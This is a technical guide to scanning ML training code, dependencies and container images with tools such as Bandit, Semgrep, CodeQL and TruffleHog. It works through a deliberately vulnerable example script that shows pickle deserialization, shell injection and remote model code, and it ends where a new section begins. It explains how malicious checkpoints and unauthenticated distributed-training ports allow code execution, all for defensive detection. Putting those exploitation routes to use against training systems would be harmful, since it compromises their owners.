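# Static analysis and dependency scanning of machine-learning training code and container images

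## What is scanned in a training stack, and how the two kinds of scanner work

Static application security testing (SAST) examines source code for security weaknesses without running it. Software composition analysis (SCA) lists a program's third-party components and matches them to known vulnerabilities. Both developed around business software, especially web applications. A machine-learning training job is also a program, usually written in Python, that reads data, adjusts a model's numerical parameters (its weights) and saves the result. It mostly runs on machines with graphics processors (GPUs). The training stack is all the code that executes in such a job, from the researchers' own scripts to compiled libraries that nobody on the team chose.

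SAST covers roughly the code a team wrote, and SCA covers the code it installed. Training jobs also load models, checkpoints and datasets, which don't fit neatly into either category because they look like data but some can run code.

### An example project

The invented project below is small enough to print in full, and later sections scan it. It fine-tunes a text classifier, which means that it takes a model someone else trained and continues the training on new examples. The main file is `train.py`:

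```python
import subprocess

import numpy as np
import torch
import yaml
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification

HF_TOKEN = "hf_EXAMPLE0000000000000000000000000000"

with open("config.yaml") as f:
    cfg = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)

subprocess.run("mkdir -p " + cfg["out_dir"], shell=True, check=True)

model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    cfg["model"], trust_remote_code=True, token=HF_TOKEN
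)
model.load_state_dict(torch.load(cfg["checkpoint"], map_location="cpu"))
model.to("cuda").train()

data = np.load(cfg["features"], allow_pickle=True).item()
ids = torch.tensor(data["input_ids"])
labels = torch.tensor(data["labels"])

optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=cfg["lr"])
size = cfg["batch_size"]
for epoch in range(cfg["epochs"]):
    for i in range(0, len(ids), size):
        out = model(
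            input_ids=ids[i:i + size].to("cuda"),
            labels=labels[i:i + size].to("cuda"),
        )
        out.loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
        optimizer.zero_grad()

torch.save(model.state_dict(), cfg["out_dir"] + "/model.pt")
```

Its settings are in `config.yaml`:

```yaml
model: example-lab/text-classifier
checkpoint: checkpoints/last.pt
features: data/features.npy
out_dir: runs/001
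batch_size: 32
epochs: 3
lr: 0.00002
```

`requirements.txt` names the packages to install:

```
torch==2.5.1
transformers==4.46.3
ray==2.9.1
pillow==10.0.0
```

And the `Dockerfile` is the recipe for the container image, the bundle of files that the cluster unpacks and runs:

```dockerfile
FROM nvidia/cuda:12.4.1-cudnn-runtime-ubuntu22.04

RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends \
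    python3 python3-pip git

WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip3 install -r requirements.txt
COPY train.py config.yaml ./

CMD ["python3", "train.py"]
```

The versions are deliberately old. PyTorch (the `torch` package) had reached version 2.14 by September 2026. Transformers is a library for downloading and running published models, Ray distributes work across several machines, and Pillow reads images.

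Six lines of `train.py` deserve suspicion. `HF_TOKEN` is a password for Hugging Face, the site where people share models, and anyone who can read the file can use it. `yaml.load` with this loader can build arbitrary Python objects from the configuration file. The `mkdir` line inserts the `out_dir` setting into a shell command, so a value of `runs/001; some-other-command` runs the other command too. `trust_remote_code=True` downloads and runs Python files that the model's author placed beside the weights.

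`torch.load` and `np.load` can both read pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing a function and calling it. Python's documentation, quoted in Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), warns that a malicious pickle "will execute arbitrary code during unpickling". Rebuilding objects from a file in a way that can run hidden code is called unsafe deserialization.

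NVIDIA's security team scanned about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people ran on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2020 and 2023. The team found more than 140 distinct credentials that still worked and over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through pandas, joblib or NumPy. One user called `np.load` with `allow_pickle=True` in a loop over a whole directory. NVIDIA conceded that competition code is written more hastily than most, but a similar review of over 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories on GitHub found the same range of problems.

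### The layers

The table follows the example from top to bottom and gives the usual reach of each kind of scanner.

| Layer | In the example | SAST | SCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script or notebook | `train.py` | Yes | No |
| Configuration | `config.yaml`, `Dockerfile` | Only with rules for that file format | No |
| Python packages | The four in `requirements.txt` and everything they pull in | Possible, but teams seldom do it | Yes, by name and version |
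| Compiled libraries | Image decoders inside the Pillow package | No | Only if the scanner can identify them |
| CUDA | NVIDIA's GPU libraries | No | In part |
| Operating-system packages | Ubuntu's `python3` and `git` | No | Yes, from the system's package records |
| Container image | All of the above, bundled | The `Dockerfile` only | Yes, by unpacking the image |

Pip, the Python package installer, downloads most packages as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that may contain compiled code. Some of that code consists of vendored libraries, which are copies of other people's libraries shipped inside the package. These often don't appear in an inventory of package names.

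CUDA can enter the same image by two routes. The base image supplies one copy, and the `torch` wheel supplies or pulls in its own. The `torch` version number doesn't determine the CUDA version, so two teams can both have `torch` 2.12 and run different GPU libraries. From release 2.11, the wheels on PyPI, the public index from which pip installs by default, come with CUDA 13.0, according to PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*. For release 2.12, the project also offered builds for CUDA 12.6 and 13.2, but only from its own download site, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*.

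The table omits the GPU driver and the operating-system kernel, which belong to the host machine, so a scan of the image does not reach them. It also omits the checkpoint, the feature file and the code that `trust_remote_code` fetches. These arrive only when the job runs, so an earlier scan of the repository cannot cover them unless the team stores copies there.

### How SAST works

A SAST tool first parses each file into an abstract syntax tree. In the tree for `train.py`, the `mkdir` line becomes a "call" node, with the function name `subprocess.run` on one branch and the argument `shell=True` on another. Because the tool checks the tree rather than the raw text, it doesn't flag a comment that mentions `shell=True`, and it treats a call split over four lines the same as a call on one line.

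Next the tool compares the tree with its rules. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, builds a tree for each file and runs small checks on the nodes. Semgrep covers more than 30 languages, and its rules resemble the code they match. For example, the pattern `subprocess.$FN(..., shell=True, ...)`, from Portland State University's teaching notes *SAST and Secrets Detection*, matches any call to a function in the `subprocess` module that passes `shell=True`, whatever the other arguments. Security firms have also written such rules for machine-learning code. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) presents an early set.

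A pattern like this also matches a harmless command with fixed text. Some tools therefore add a third step, taint analysis, which traces whether data from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous operation. The rule's author lists the sources where untrusted data enters, the sinks it must not reach, and the sanitizers that make it safe. In the Portland State example, the sources are the parameters of a web request, the sinks are shell commands, and the sanitizer is `shlex.quote`, a function that neutralizes special characters. This rule does not flag a fixed command, because it contains no untrusted data.

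Tracing data through a program requires more analysis than matching code patterns. According to Microsoft's *How does CodeQL analyze code?*, GitHub's scanner CodeQL turns the source code into a database, runs queries against it, and interprets the results. The database contains the syntax tree, a graph of how data flows through the program, and a graph of the order in which statements can execute, according to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*. The free edition of Semgrep also traces data, but only within a single file. If someone moved the `yaml.load` call from `train.py` into a helper module, the free edition would no longer connect the configuration to the shell command.

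The pattern rule matches the `mkdir` line, but the taint rule from the teaching notes does not, because `out_dir` comes from a file rather than a web request. Whether the line should be flagged depends on who can write to `config.yaml`, and neither tool has that information.

### How SCA works

SCA starts with an inventory. A scanner can read `requirements.txt`, which yields four names, or examine the installed environment, which yields many more. `train.py` imports NumPy and the YAML library although `requirements.txt` lists neither; they are present because Transformers depends on them. A scanner can write the inventory as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components.

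The scanner then looks up each component in databases of advisories. An advisory is a published record of which versions of a component a vulnerability affects and which version fixes it. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), a typical advisory, lists every version of the PyPI package `torch` before 2.6.0 as affected and describes a way to run code on the victim's machine through `torch.load`. The example project has version 2.5.1, so the scanner reports a match. The scanner doesn't open `train.py`, so the script's contents don't affect the report.

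The matching depends heavily on names. A second flaw in `torch.load`, fixed in version 2.10.0, became public in January 2026. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists the package as `pytorch`, but the package people install from PyPI is `torch`. The record also lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as affected. A scanner with only this record would report the example project as clean. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) keeps a separate database and filed the same flaw under `torch` in *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). The Linux distribution Debian tracks the flaw for its own `pytorch` package, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists version 2.6.0 in one of its releases as vulnerable. The result of an SCA scan therefore depends on which databases the scanner consults, as well as on what is installed.

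The `torch.load` line in `train.py` shows how the findings of the two kinds of scan can be related. The function has an option, `weights_only`, that restricts loading to tensors (arrays of numbers) and a short list of permitted types. Before version 2.6 the option was off by default, as the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained when announcing the switch in *BC-Breaking Change*. The example project runs 2.5.1 and does not set the option, so its `torch.load` is an ordinary unpickler, and a SAST rule can flag it. The 2025 advisory concerns a flaw in the restricted mode, which this project does not use. Upgrading to 2.6.0 would fix that flaw and also turn the restricted mode on without any edit to `train.py`. The 2026 flaw would remain until 2.10.0. PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

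### The terms in a scan report

A finding is a single scanner alert that nobody has yet judged true or false. In the Portland State notes, Semgrep produces nine findings on a deliberately vulnerable web application, three of them about the same line. Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, how much it matters to the system being scanned, and what to do about it.

A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability, such as CVE-2025-32434 for the 2025 flaw in `torch.load`. A CWE identifies a type of weakness. CWE-502, unsafe deserialization, applies to both that CVE and the `np.load` line in `train.py`, which has no CVE because it is the team's own code.

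Most advisories carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The January 2026 flaw scores 8.8, based on a set of ratings: an attacker can deliver the attack over a network without an account or special conditions, but needs someone to load the file. The score describes the flaw in general, not the risk to a particular job. PyPA's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) gives 9.8 to a flaw in PyTorch's tools for distributed computing, and notes that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended. That score means very little for a team that trains on one machine and never uses those tools.

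Precision is the share of findings that are real, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that are found. Suppose a scanner produces ten findings on a project that has eight real vulnerabilities, and six of the ten are real. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A scanner can raise its recall by flagging nearly everything, but this lowers its precision, so it is hard to judge a scanner by either figure alone.

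Reachability is whether the program can call the vulnerable function. The example project installs Pillow, but `train.py` opens no images, so a flaw in one of Pillow's image decoders is probably unreachable. Reading `train.py` isn't enough to be certain, because `trust_remote_code` allows Python files that come with the model to run, and those files may call any installed package. A team can publish a reachability judgement as a VEX statement, a machine-readable record of whether a vulnerability affects a product and why.

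### Who could attack a training job, and for what

The most obvious attacker is someone who publishes something the team downloads. The Hacker News reported on two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, which gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Researchers thought the models were more a demonstration than a live campaign, but the technique worked. Storing weights in a safer format does not remove the risk if the model comes with Python files. Checkmarx, which sells code scanners, advises rejecting `trust_remote_code` and reviewing any code that accompanies a model. A dataset's publisher could attack in a similar way through the `np.load` line.

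A package's author can do the same, and so can a stranger who registers a misspelling of a popular package name. NVIDIA's team saw imports of `panda` and `mathplotlib`, misspellings of `pandas` and `matplotlib`, in the Kaggle files.

An attacker on the cluster's network may not need anyone to download anything. Distributed training splits a job over machines that constantly exchange data. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its distributed components send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and don't check authorization, so anybody with access to the network can run code with the rights of the user who started the job. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Ray 2.9.1, the version in the example. Ray exchanges pickled data on a network port, which lets an attacker run code on the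 server without logging in. A compromised server can then attack every client that connects to it.

Insiders, the last group, can plant code in files their colleagues use without having to break in. In announcing the new `torch.load` default, mikaylagawarecki cited an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who had sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting code in model checkpoints.

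In the example, an attacker immediately gets the Hugging Face token, and with it any private models the account can open. The weights may be worth stealing, and so is the computing power. PyTorch's policy calls the GPU machines that test its own code "a lucrative target for resource misuse". An attacker could also alter the model while leaving everything running. Wang and colleagues collected 529 published vulnerabilities in open-source software for large language models and tied 35.5% to model tampering, 21.1% to abuse of GPUs and 18.1% to exposure of sensitive datasets. The same kinds of gain apply to training, but I would not assume the same proportions, since half of the vulnerabilities were in applications and only 67 were in training frameworks.

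Running the job in a container may only partly limit the damage. The documentation for TorchServe, PyTorch's software for serving models, warns that a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted model archive.

### How this differs from a web application

Web applications receive requests from strangers, so their designers know where hostile input enters, and rule writers have relied on that knowledge. By default, CodeQL treats only remote sources, such as web requests, as untrusted. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, gives the usual reasoning that an attacker who controls your local files has already largely compromised your system.

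By default, CodeQL does not treat local files as untrusted. This is sensible for a web server but close to the opposite of what a training job needs. A job like the example receives no web requests, and its untrusted input is in local files downloaded from other people. GitHub offers a setting that adds files, command-line arguments and environment variables to CodeQL's untrusted sources, but its documentation limits support to Java, Kotlin and C#, and most training code is in Python.

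NVIDIA's team also suspected that researchers do not think of themselves as targets, since they usually run no production service. Some of the riskiest behaviour in the stack is documented. Under PyTorch's policy, the dangers listed under secure use, including untrusted models and the open network connections of distributed training, do not count as PyTorch vulnerabilities. With some disputed exceptions, these dangers get no CVE, so an SCA scan has nothing to match. SAST rules or a person reading the code must find them instead.

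Rules written for web applications are still worth running on a training stack. Wang and colleagues found that 81.5% of the vulnerabilities they collected were familiar types, such as path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside its folder), injection and weak access control. Many were in the tools around training, such as the logging and operations platforms teams use to track models. Those platforms have web interfaces and logins, so the rules' assumption that attacks arrive in a request works well enough for them.

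## Scanning training scripts and notebooks

Scanning a team's own training code starts with converting notebooks to Python files, because most scanners cannot read notebooks. Pattern scanners, a data-flow scanner and a secrets scanner then run in turn, and someone merges their results. The commands below cover every step before the merge. The first command creates new files, so it is best to work in a scratch copy of the repository.

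```bash
# 1. Notebooks to Python files
find . -name '*.ipynb' | while read -r nb; do
  jupyter nbconvert --to python --output "$(basename "$nb" .ipynb)_nb" "$nb"
done

# 2. Pattern scanners
bandit -r . -f json -o ../bandit.json
semgrep --config p/python --config p/trailofbits --config rules/ \
  --json -o ../semgrep.json .

# 3. Data-flow scanner
codeql database create ../codeql-db --language=python --source-root=.
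codeql database analyze ../codeql-db \
  codeql/python-queries:codeql-suites/python-security-extended.qls \
  --download --format=sarif-latest --output=../codeql.sarif

# 4. Secrets scanner
docker run --rm -v "$PWD:/pwd" trufflesecurity/trufflehog:latest \
  filesystem /pwd --json > ../secrets.json
```

Semgrep downloads the rule sets `p/python` and `p/trailofbits`, and the `rules/` folder holds the team's own rules. TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys. The latest release of Bandit is 1.9.4, from February 2026, according to the package page *Bandit* from PyCQA, which maintains the tool. Older versions lack some of the rules described below.

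### Converting notebooks

A Jupyter notebook stores code, notes and results together as JSON, a text format for structured data, so each line of code is a quoted string. Selvi (2023), in *Using Semgrep with Jupyter Notebook files*, found that Semgrep skipped these files and that a notebook that loaded a pickled model produced no finding.

Bandit is more misleading because its scan appears to work. In a Bandit discussion on GitHub, a user described pasting known errors into a Python file and a notebook. Bandit found the errors in the Python file, but for the notebook it counted the lines and reported nothing wrong. This is probably because a notebook's JSON is also valid Python syntax, so Bandit parses the whole notebook as one dictionary of harmless strings.

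Selvi's solution was an addition to Semgrep's "extract mode", which pulled code out of one file format and scanned it as another. The developers removed extract mode as of version 1.65.0, according to Semgrep's *Deprecated experiments*, and Semgrep's current list of languages does not include notebooks. The configuration file for CodeQL's Python support listed only the `.py` extension in a copy from late 2024, and Snyk, a commercial scanner, also reads only `.py` files. The feature request *Enhance SAST to scan Jupyter notebook files* describes the same gap in GitLab's scanner.

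Some products can read notebooks. SonarSource's *Python* lists them among the formats that SonarQube Server 2026.5 supports, and OpenText's *Analyzing Python and Jupyter Notebooks* describes similar support. Ruff, a free tool that checks Python code for many kinds of error, can also read them directly. This feature began as an opt-in trial in Ruff's *Experimental release for Jupyter notebook integration*. The tools in the commands above still need notebooks to be converted first.

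The conversion command writes `explore_nb.py` beside `explore.ipynb`. The `_nb` suffix prevents the conversion of `train.ipynb` from overwriting an existing `train.py`. The converted script omits cell outputs, including any token someone printed, so the secrets scanner should read the original notebook, which TruffleHog can do.

Notebooks also let people run shell commands by starting a line with an exclamation mark. After conversion, these lines become calls to `get_ipython().system(...)`, which Bandit's shell rules do not cover. People can run cells in any order, but a data-flow scanner has to assume the order in the file.

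### What each scanner adds and costs

Bandit is free, needs no account and comes with built-in rules. But it checks each node of the syntax tree separately, so it cannot distinguish a fixed file name from one supplied by an untrusted user, and it reports many trivial issues.

Semgrep has rules for particular libraries and makes it easy to write more. According to its language list, the free edition analyses Python one function at a time. The paid edition follows data across files and has more than 710 additional rules for Python. Its documentation lists `torch`, `numpy`, `pandas`, `joblib` and `dill` among the deserialization libraries covered, so the paid edition suits training code better than a scanner built only around web frameworks.

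CodeQL takes the most effort because it has to build a database first, and private repositories generally need a paid licence. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* describes a default set of queries and a larger "security-extended" set, which the command above uses. By default, CodeQL treats only remote input as untrusted, so it has little to trace in `train.py`. It is more useful if the repository also contains a labelling tool, a dashboard or a model server. If a repository contains only training scripts and time is short, CodeQL is the scan to drop. All these kinds of scanner miss known vulnerabilities, so an empty report is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

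### Scanning for secrets

A secrets scanner needs its own run because it looks for different evidence. TruffleHog has a detector for each type of credential it supports, usually a pattern that matches the key's text, and it can then check with the service whether the key still works. The option `--only-verified` limits the report to keys that passed this check. This is sensible when scanning millions of other people's files, but in a single repository the unverified matches are usually few enough to read, and some will be real keys that the scanner could not test.

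The invented token in `train.py` would not appear with `--only-verified`, since no service accepts it. TruffleHog can also miss a real key if it has no detector for that service, or if the code joins the key together from two strings. The `filesystem` command reads only the current files. Deleted keys remain in the repository's history, which TruffleHog's `git` command searches. Deleting a live key from the code does not disable it, so its owner also has to revoke it.

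Bandit's rule B105 instead looks for text assigned to a variable with a name like `password` or `token`, so it flags `HF_TOKEN`. In machine learning, however, a token is usually a piece of text that a model processes, so the rule can also flag variables that hold no secret. Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues, in *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, ran Bandit on 278 projects and removed false alarms by hand. Even so, their printed example of a hard-coded password is a variable called `_TOKEN` whose value is the standard placeholder for an unknown word.

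### The rules that matter, line by line

The table pairs the suspicious code in `train.py` with a rule that flags it.

| Code in `train.py` | Rule | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| `HF_TOKEN = "hf_..."` | Bandit B105 | Read the token from the environment or a secrets manager |
| `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | Bandit B506 | `yaml.safe_load(f)` |
| `subprocess.run("mkdir -p " + ..., shell=True)` | Bandit B602 | `os.makedirs(...)` |
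| `from_pretrained(...)` without a revision | Bandit B615 | Name an exact commit |
| `trust_remote_code=True` | The custom rule below | Remove it, or review and pin the code |
| `torch.load(...)` | Bandit B614 | `weights_only=True`, or the safetensors format |
| `np.load(..., allow_pickle=True)` | Trail of Bits `pickles-in-numpy` | Save plain arrays |

Bandit rates the shell command's severity by how the program builds it. A fixed string with `shell=True` is low severity, but the `mkdir` line is high because it joins text to a setting. Bandit also reports `import subprocess` separately, at low severity, so a single shell command can account for two findings.

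Bandit's rule for `torch.load` now flags every call that lacks `weights_only=True`, according to *B614*. A code change in the Bandit repository shows that an earlier version also exempted any call with `map_location="cpu"`, but that argument only sets the device for the tensors and doesn't affect whether hidden code runs. `train.py` uses this argument, so the old rule would not have flagged its `torch.load` call.

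B614 also produces false positives. A user, Chris-tpt, reported that Bandit 1.8.3 flagged `torch.jit.load`, which has no `weights_only` option. The user also noted that the rule ignores the installed PyTorch version, although `weights_only=True` has been the default for `torch.load` since PyTorch 2.6. Whether a flagged call is dangerous therefore depends on the PyTorch version and on who could have written the checkpoint.

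Bandit's *B615* flags Hugging Face downloads made with `from_pretrained`, `load_dataset`, `hf_hub_download` or `snapshot_download` unless the call names an exact commit. A branch name such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0` does not count, because someone who takes over the model's account can point either at new files, while a commit identifier always refers to the same files. According to Bandit, the rule has existed since version 1.8.6, and the release notes for 1.9.4 list a fix for false alarms when the revision comes from a variable.

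Nearly every project will fail this check for unpinned downloads. *Silent Injection*, by the rule's creators, Hinds and Kammel, examined 1,668 public GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face's libraries and classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and two as safe. Such a common finding is easy to ignore, but fixing it takes only one extra argument.

Pinning works only if the software loads the pinned revision. A 2026 advisory reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* described a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM could load some of the model's code and weights from the default branch even when the user had named a revision. Bandit would not have flagged that configuration.

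`eval` and `exec`, the Python functions that run a string as code, are common in research projects, though `train.py` contains neither. Bhuiyan and colleagues give the example `exec("import cores.symbols." + model_name)`, which picks a network design by name. Anyone who controls the model name can run any Python code. Bandit flags `exec` as B102 and `eval` as B307. These rules are also worth running on the Python files that `trust_remote_code` downloads, once the team has a local copy at a fixed commit.

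### The Trail of Bits rules

General Python scanning rules match calls to `pickle.load`. They can miss scripts that unpickle files through machine-learning libraries, because those libraries call pickle internally. The security firm Trail of Bits read the libraries' source code and published 11 Semgrep rules for the patterns it found.

Five of them cover code execution through pickle or a similar mechanism in NumPy, pandas, PyTorch's loading functions, PyTorch's packaging module, and distributed training. The distributed-training rule matches four functions, such as `broadcast_object_list`, that send Python objects from one machine to the others. PyTorch pickles the objects before sending them, so a hostile machine in the group can run code on the rest. A sixth rule covers pandas functions that parse web pages or XML, because a crafted document can make the parser read other files.

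The remaining five are mostly about correctness and speed. One flags random numbers generated with NumPy inside a PyTorch dataset. PyTorch loads data with several worker processes, which can each start with the same random state and so make identical "random" changes to the training images. Another flags NumPy functions inside a PyTorch model, which can prevent the model from being exported to other formats. These warnings are useful, but counting them as security findings inflates the total.

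The NumPy rule matches `numpy.load(..., allow_pickle=$VALUE)` and then tests the value with a regular expression that accepts `True` or any positive whole number, because Python treats `allow_pickle=1` as true. It does not flag `allow_pickle=False`. Semgrep resolves `np` to `numpy`, so the rule flags the line in `train.py`. The rule would miss `allow_pickle=cfg["pickle"]`, where the value is known only when the program runs, and a plain `np.load(path)` under NumPy 1.16.0 or earlier, which allowed pickles by default.

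### Writing a custom rule

Neither the Trail of Bits set nor Bandit's *Test Plugins*, the list of Bandit's rules, has a rule for `trust_remote_code`. Users often misunderstand the option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, read about 600 developer discussions and found many people who thought it merely allowed the library to load a model's metadata. A team can write its own Semgrep rule and explain the danger in the message:

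```yaml
rules:
  - id: remote-model-code
    languages: [python]
    severity: HIGH
    message: >-
      This call can download Python files from the model's repository
      and run them. Review the files and pin the revision to a commit.
    patterns:
      - pattern: $F(..., trust_remote_code=$V, ...)
      - pattern-not: $F(..., trust_remote_code=False, ...)
```

`$F` stands for any function and `$V` for any value. The `pattern-not` line excludes calls that turn the option off. The rule still matches `trust_remote_code=True`, as in `train.py`, and `trust_remote_code=args.trust`, where a command-line option sets the value. The Trail of Bits NumPy rule doesn't match values of that kind. Matching them produces more findings to read, but training scripts often take their settings from outside the code, and a rule that matched only `True` would miss those scripts.

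It is worth testing a rule before relying on it. Semgrep can check a rule against a small Python file with the expected results marked in comments:

```python
# ruleid: remote-model-code
AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, trust_remote_code=True)

# ruleid: remote-model-code
AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, trust_remote_code=args.trust)

# ok: remote-model-code
AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, trust_remote_code=False)
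```

If the rule is in `remote-model-code.yaml` and the test code is in `remote-model-code.py` in the same folder, running `semgrep --test` there reports any line where the rule's result differs from the comment. The rule misses calls that unpack their options from a dictionary, such as `from_pretrained(name, **options)`. A second rule with the pattern `get_ipython().system(...)` would cover the shell commands in converted notebooks.

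A script can pass this rule and still save untrusted remote code to disk. In a note published by the CERT Coordination Center in September, Kemerer (2026) described a function in Transformers that could download and save remote files before checking `trust_remote_code`. The note advises users to inspect or clear the folder where the library keeps these files.

### Merging the results

Several tools often report the same line. In the example, TruffleHog and Bandit could both report a real `HF_TOKEN`. The simplest way to handle these duplicates is to group findings by file and line and keep the name of every rule that matched.

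Grouping by CWE works less well. Bandit's documentation lists B614 under CWE-94 (code injection), but the Bandit 1.8.3 output in shuciran's *Finding and Fixing Weaknesses in AI Code* lists it under CWE-502. Line numbers also need some tolerance, because the `from_pretrained` call in `train.py` spans three lines and two tools may report different ones. Before release 1.9.4, Bandit could also report the wrong line for a password inside a multi-line call.

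Secrets should be grouped by value. Researchers copy notebooks freely, and one key in forty copies is still one key to revoke.

Published counts can also include duplicates. Bhuiyan and colleagues reported 3,964 weaknesses, but they counted all 110 hard-coded passwords twice, once under each of two CWE numbers.

### NVIDIA's scan of Kaggle

The best-known use of this procedure on training code is the 2023 scan by NVIDIA's security team, the source of the Kaggle figures in the previous section. The team converted the notebooks with nbconvert and ran Semgrep with 162 rules from the default Python and Trail of Bits sets. It dropped the Trail of Bits rule on memory pinning, a performance setting, because it found no direct way to exploit the pattern. The team ran TruffleHog separately with `--only-verified` and counted each distinct secret once, which gave about 140 live credentials.

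The figure of more than 45,000 pickle loads may count the same load more than once, because many of the 3.5 million Kaggle files are saved versions of other files. It is still far higher than the number of direct imports of the `pickle` module, which was almost 5,000, so a scan that looked only for `import pickle` would have missed most of the exposure. ONNX, a safer format for storing models, had nine direct imports.

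NVIDIA noted that all the files came from one site, where people rarely have to collect their own data, and that TruffleHog could only find the types of credentials it supports. The Semgrep totals partly reflected the choice of rules, since a set with many deserialization rules will produce many deserialization findings, and the team thought only some of them were exploitable. NVIDIA found no models or objects loaded from a source that an attacker could easily hijack, and none of the web addresses in the files were known to be associated with malware.

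The team packaged its method as lintML, a tool that runs TruffleHog and Semgrep with one command and converts notebooks automatically. Its author wanted few alerts, all worth acting on, and ideally none on most runs. That is a good aim for a research group, but the tool is a risky choice now because its last change was on 12 September 2023, five days after the project began, according to a 2025 Ecosyste.ms listing. Running the two scanners directly gives the same coverage with current versions.

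### How the choice of scanner shapes the results

NVIDIA's warning about the choice of rules applies to every count of scanner findings. Bhuiyan and colleagues scanned 36,022 Python scripts from supervised learning projects. The most frequent weakness was "use of potentially dangerous function", which accounted for 1,328 of the 3,964 findings. This category includes statements that only import `pickle` or `subprocess`. They also found that most scripts with a possible command injection contained a potentially dangerous function. Some of this overlap must be automatic, because a script has to import `subprocess` before calling it.

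Training scripts contained about 24% of the weaknesses and testing scripts about 40%, with some scripts in both groups. These shares are rough because the sorting relied mainly on finding the words "train" and "test" in the scripts' names and contents.

The 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues is larger and deals more directly with remote model code. It covers five sites that host models: Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Of 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, 36,697 (1.74%) came with custom Python code. Across all five sites, about 46,000 repositories did.

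Those repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them leftovers that never run when someone loads the model. To leave these out, the researchers began with the files that the loading software runs directly, such as `hubconf.py` or any file with a name beginning `modeling_`. They traced function calls from those files with a tool called JARVIS and kept only the code that loading could reach, which left 67,009 files, about 52%. Python programs can choose what to import while running, and this kind of tracing cannot always follow those imports, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

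They then ran Bandit 1.8.6, Semgrep 1.139.0 and CodeQL 2.15.0 on the same files. On Hugging Face, Bandit produced roughly 95,000 findings, of which 74,298 (78%) were `assert` statements. An `assert` stops the program if a condition is false. Bandit flags it because Python skips these checks when it runs in optimized mode, which matters if a program uses one to check a password. Model code typically uses them to check that an array has the right shape. Hard-coded passwords were the next largest group, at about 11%, and the problem with the word "token" probably explains many of them. Unpinned downloads made up 4%. The most common high-severity finding, a web-template setting, occurred 56 times.

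Semgrep's findings were very different. Of those with a CWE label, 65% were unsafe deserialization and 19% were uses of `eval`. The main problem in model code therefore appears to be pickle in Semgrep's results and careless error handling in Bandit's.

The 65% apparently excludes findings from Semgrep's most frequent rule on Hugging Face, "numpy in pytorch", which produced 42% of all findings. This is evidently the Trail of Bits rule about NumPy functions inside models, which concerns correctness and seems to have no CWE label. With those findings included, unsafe deserialization accounts for about 38% of the total.

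CodeQL's results were the most lopsided, with a single query, "Timing attack against secret", producing 34,132 alerts on Hugging Face, over 98% of the total. All the other queries together produced only about 530. The query looks for code that takes slightly longer to compare a secret with another value when more characters match, which can let an attacker guess the secret piece by piece. The alerts seem more likely to come from confusion between language-model tokens and access tokens than from widespread careless handling of secrets, which is how Siddiq and colleagues interpret them. Code for language models constantly compares tokens, and a query that recognizes secrets by their names could easily match those too. The query is also experimental, so a team that runs CodeQL's standard query sets would probably not see these alerts.

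Even the ranking of the sites depends on the scanner. The table gives the share of repositories with custom code in which each scanner found at least one issue.

| Site | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.0% | 12.5% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.2% | 38.5% | None |

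Among the three large sites, OpenCSG looks by far the worst in Bandit's results and the best in CodeQL's. The last two rows cover only 16 and 26 repositories. Copying also makes the sites harder to compare, because the totals may count the same line of code many times. OpenCSG imported thousands of repositories in bulk from elsewhere, and a popular model on Hugging Face can have thousands of derivatives with the same Python files.

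The researchers also ran YARA, a tool that searches files for the signatures of known malware, with 7,657 rules. On Hugging Face, more than 80% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and most of the other common matches were for references to virtual machines. None of these matches was clear evidence of malware.

The study does not report a manual check of the code findings. It cites an earlier measurement of about 91% precision for Bandit, but this is little help in judging whether the findings matter, since an `assert` finding is accurate whenever the line contains an `assert`. A team that does not consider these findings important can add `--skip B101` to the Bandit command, which would have removed more than three quarters of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face.

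## How much code scanners miss, and why

The best established scanner finds about four in ten known vulnerabilities in a benchmark of real Python projects. The best result on a second benchmark is about one in ten. Neither benchmark contains training scripts, so these figures are only a rough guide to scanner performance on code like `train.py`. The reasons for the misses are more applicable, because most are at least as common in training code.

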